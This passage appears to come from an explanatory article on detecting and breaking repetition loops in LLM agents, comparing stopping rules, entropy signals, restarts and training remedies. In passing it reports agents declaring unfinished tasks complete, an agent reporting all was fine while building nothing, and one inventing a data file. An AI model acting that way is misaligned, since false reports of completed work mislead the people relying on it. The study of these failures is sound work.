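To detect stagnant reasoning, a program has to recognise the same idea in different words. It can use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used them to decide when a writer agent and a critic agent should stop revising an answer. If $e_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$, the distance from the previous draft is

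$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The program stops when the distance has been below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six drafts. Shrivastava's code labels this signal "entropy", but it doesn't measure the model's uncertainty.

In one case, the agents had to say whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The drafts grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and 162, while the distance fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The program stopped after the fourth draft.

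The table shows the results for 60 test questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. A model scored each final answer from 0 to 1, and the average score after six drafts was 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average drafts | Change in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance between drafts | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version, which also consults a judge after each draft | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
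| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02, the margin Shrivastava had chosen. But a fixed limit of three drafts saved more, so measuring the distance had no advantage over lowering the limit. The full version used many tokens because it had to run the judge. With a rule that waited for the critic's approval, the loop always ran for all six drafts, so this was another exit that depended on a model and didn't work.

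Choosing each question's highest-scoring draft afterwards would have raised the average score by 0.115. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best draft is the main unsolved problem. But some of the 0.115 gain is probably noise, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above average even if the drafts are equally good.

HotpotQA answers are short, so revision had little to improve, and the same small model served as writer, critic and judge. Embeddings may also miss a small but important change, such as an added "not". Tacheny (2025) warns in *Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity is a biased measure.

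### No change in the task's state

A detector can also check whether anything in the agent's environment has changed, regardless of what the agent writes. The open-source assistant zeptoclaw checks for three unchanged screens in a row. Another open-source program, revka, checks for five calls to the same tool with different arguments but identical results. Revka's check would catch the agent that keeps guessing filenames, which both rules in the earlier table missed.

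A check for repeated results could also raise a false alarm for an agent that creates five folders, because each successful command may return the same empty result. Checking for file changes can mislead as well. An agent that reads five useful reviews leaves its files unchanged, while the agent that kept deleting and restoring the battery life changed its file at every step without making progress. A better check would measure progress toward the goal, for example by counting how many required prices the agent has found, but this is difficult when the goal is vague.

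### Falling action entropy

All these methods detect a loop only after the agent has repeated something or stopped making progress. Keyu Duan, Michael Shieh, Lijun Wu and Longxu Dou try to give an earlier warning for terminal agents, which work through a command line. They compute action entropy from the model's token probabilities and report that it drifts away from normal tens to hundreds of turns before repetition begins. Their research note is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

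Their detector uses the Mann-Whitney U test to compare the entropies in a sliding window of recent actions with those from runs without loops. The test pairs every recent value with every normal one and counts how often the recent value is lower. For example, if the recent values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 bits and the normal ones are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, while chance alone would give about six. With so few values, a result at least this extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so a useful window has to be longer.

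Testing for a loop at every turn raises the chance of a false alarm during a run. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, 87% of 200-turn runs without a loop would trigger at least one. The true figure is lower because the tests use overlapping windows, but a developer would still have to set the threshold by how often whole runs trigger a false alarm.

Entropy can also fall because the agent is doing well. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues) found a strong correlation between falling entropy and high-quality tool calls. Checking for falling entropy can miss failures too. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues) reports that a model's reasoning can settle into fixed templates that ignore the input while its entropy remains stable.

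Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, instead look for a rise in entropy, which measures how evenly an agent's last five or so calls are spread over different tools. They treat a sudden increase to a high level as the start of a "meltdown". In their 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks, the strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. They describe repeating the same tool calls as part of a meltdown, but repetition lowers this entropy, so their detector would probably miss it. It could also flag a normal sequence of searching, reading, editing and testing as a meltdown.

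### Gradual drift and sudden repetition

The slow decline in terminal agents doesn't necessarily contradict *Circular Reasoning*, which found that entropy within a single reply stays high until just before exact repetition and then falls sharply. The two studies measure different things. An agent produces one action per turn, with new observations in between, so similar actions accumulate slowly in its context. Within a reply, a sentence can be repeated immediately, and the probability of another copy can rise within a few sentences.

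Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose each action has an entropy of either 0 or 1 bit. If the number of zero-entropy actions in a window of ten rises from one to three, six and then nine, the average falls from 0.9 bits to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, even though no action had an intermediate value.

Loops within a reply can also build up gradually, since the CUSUM predictor often detected repeating ideas in the model's internal activity before the words repeated. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse is abrupt in one class of mathematical models, and that entropy can't give early warning of it there. If the drift that Duan, Shieh and colleagues report is real, terminal agents may not belong to that class.

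### Changing how the agent chooses

When a program detects a possible loop, it can make the model's choices more random. Duan, Shieh and colleagues tested an adaptive temperature and, as an alternative, a summary of the agent's history. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

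Raising the temperature reduced loops by 14% for Klear and 40% for Qwen3-Coder, more than summaries did, but most loops remained. Duan, Shieh and colleagues still prefer summaries because these better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Pipis and colleagues showed in graph experiments that randomness works well against small errors but can't supply a step the model hasn't learned.

Lee and Choi's remedy is more selective. When their rules flag a possible loop, the program asks the model whether it is stuck, without showing it what triggered the flag. If the model confirms the loop, the program generates four alternative actions, removes any that would continue the loop and has the model choose among the rest. In one example, the agent kept pasting from an empty clipboard, and one alternative was to type the web address directly.

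For Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised success by 2.0 percentage points, or about seven of the 361 tasks. The agent completed only 34 of 192 analyzed tasks in which the detector went off. These tasks may have been especially hard, so the low success rate doesn't show that the remedy was harmful. However, when Lee and Choi tested loop recovery alone on the larger Qwen3-VL-30B, the agent more often declared unfinished tasks complete. They therefore added a second check, which lets the agent end a task only if every sampled action agrees. With both checks, success rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, but the agent used 19% more prompt tokens and took 10% more time.

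### Changing the context

A program could instead add a warning that the agent is repeating itself. Lee and Choi tried this with Qwen3-VL-30B, and the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases. It eventually failed in 92.8% of the cases where it received a warning. The overall success rate was 37.0%, still slightly higher than without warnings. Lee and Choi think that larger models make better use of such text.

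Summaries are riskier. Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that they reduced loops, but Chen and colleagues found that they increased them. This may depend on timing, since summarizing a run that is going well can remove the record of completed work, while summarizing as a loop develops can remove many of the similar actions that make another repeat more likely. Even then, the agent may return to the same loop. After a summary, OpenClaw checks the next few calls and stops the run if the same call returns the same result three times. This check is on by default, unlike OpenClaw's main loop detector.

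Starting again with an empty context is a more drastic remedy. The Pragmatic Engineer traces a popular version to the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. In a Ralph loop, a script repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt. Each time, the agent starts with an empty context, picks a task from a written plan, works on it and saves the results in files. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rates the technique "Assess", its label for ideas worth exploring.

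The files have to replace the agent's memory. A summary of a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a setup with a list of features, a progress file, the code's version history and a record of which features pass their tests. If the files don't mention failed attempts, the next agent may repeat them. A restart also doesn't remove false information from the files. If the laptop agent invented battery_tests.csv before the restart, the new agent would have even less reason to doubt the file.

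Restarts can save money because they keep the context short. If the 50-step run in the earlier example restarted every ten steps and the agent read 10,000 tokens of files after each restart, it would use a total of 1.1 million tokens instead of 2.7 million. But this assumes the agent needs no extra steps to understand the earlier work.

Anthropic found restarts essential for long tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because summaries alone did not solve what it calls "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up work early as the context fills. It also reports that restarts made the system slower, more complicated and heavier in its token use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the evidence for storing temporary context in files "directional", citing a company blog and an interview. Khanal and colleagues found that adding a memory system did not improve any of their ten models on long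 tasks. Some developers doubt that the Ralph technique will last. The engineer Max Kanat-Alexander told The Pragmatic Engineer that it may have been a temporary hack until agent programs could do the same from a single prompt.

### Adding feedback, or a person

A Ralph loop doesn't stop on its own, so it needs a check for whether the work is done. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses a Ralph loop to turn software projects into programs for testing processor designs. The agent keeps repairing a project until the program passes fixed checks, such as running without crashing. The agent can't end the loop by declaring success, but the loop still needs a limit in case a project never passes.

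External feedback is most useful when it provides the information the agent needs to proceed. For the missing preferences file, one tool call to list the files in the folder would be enough to show whether the file exists under another name. OpenRouter's detector can also run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back. That turn costs more, but the program can limit how often this happens.

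A person can correct a misunderstanding that no automatic check covers. The blog post *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes an agent that ran at regular intervals to continue a project. It had interpreted its task as checking for changes, so it kept reporting that everything was fine and built nothing. The writer had to step in and ask what it had been doing. OpenClaw's detector might miss a similar loop because it can start a new count for each scheduled run.

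Handing the task to a person takes that person's time, and the agent may wait all night for an answer. The agent can also repeat its mistake after the person replies. OpenRouter therefore lets a new user message restart a stopped agent but keeps the count of repeated calls, so it can quickly detect a return to the loop.

### Changing the training

Training can reduce loops before an agent starts work, but it can also make them more likely. Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more probable, which can leave the agent with fewer alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, as it stopped exploring.

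*EPO* (2025) proposes a training method that keeps entropy from fluctuating sharply. In its example, entropy declined steadily from 1.2 to 0.3 while the agent's reward improved. Zhang and Zhang found that having agents reason before they act made their actions less varied during training, and they propose a two-stage method that starts with acting. Li, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reward reductions in entropy to discourage excessive tool calls. These approaches may suit different problems, since an agent needs alternatives when it is stuck but should strongly favor one action when the right one is clear.

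Chen and colleagues' training against repeated calls is more direct evidence. It reduced loops much more than either remedy in Duan, Shieh and colleagues' note, although the tasks and definitions differed. However, it didn't always raise the success rate. The training also requires access to the model's weights or a training service from its provider, so many users of closed models can't use this remedy.
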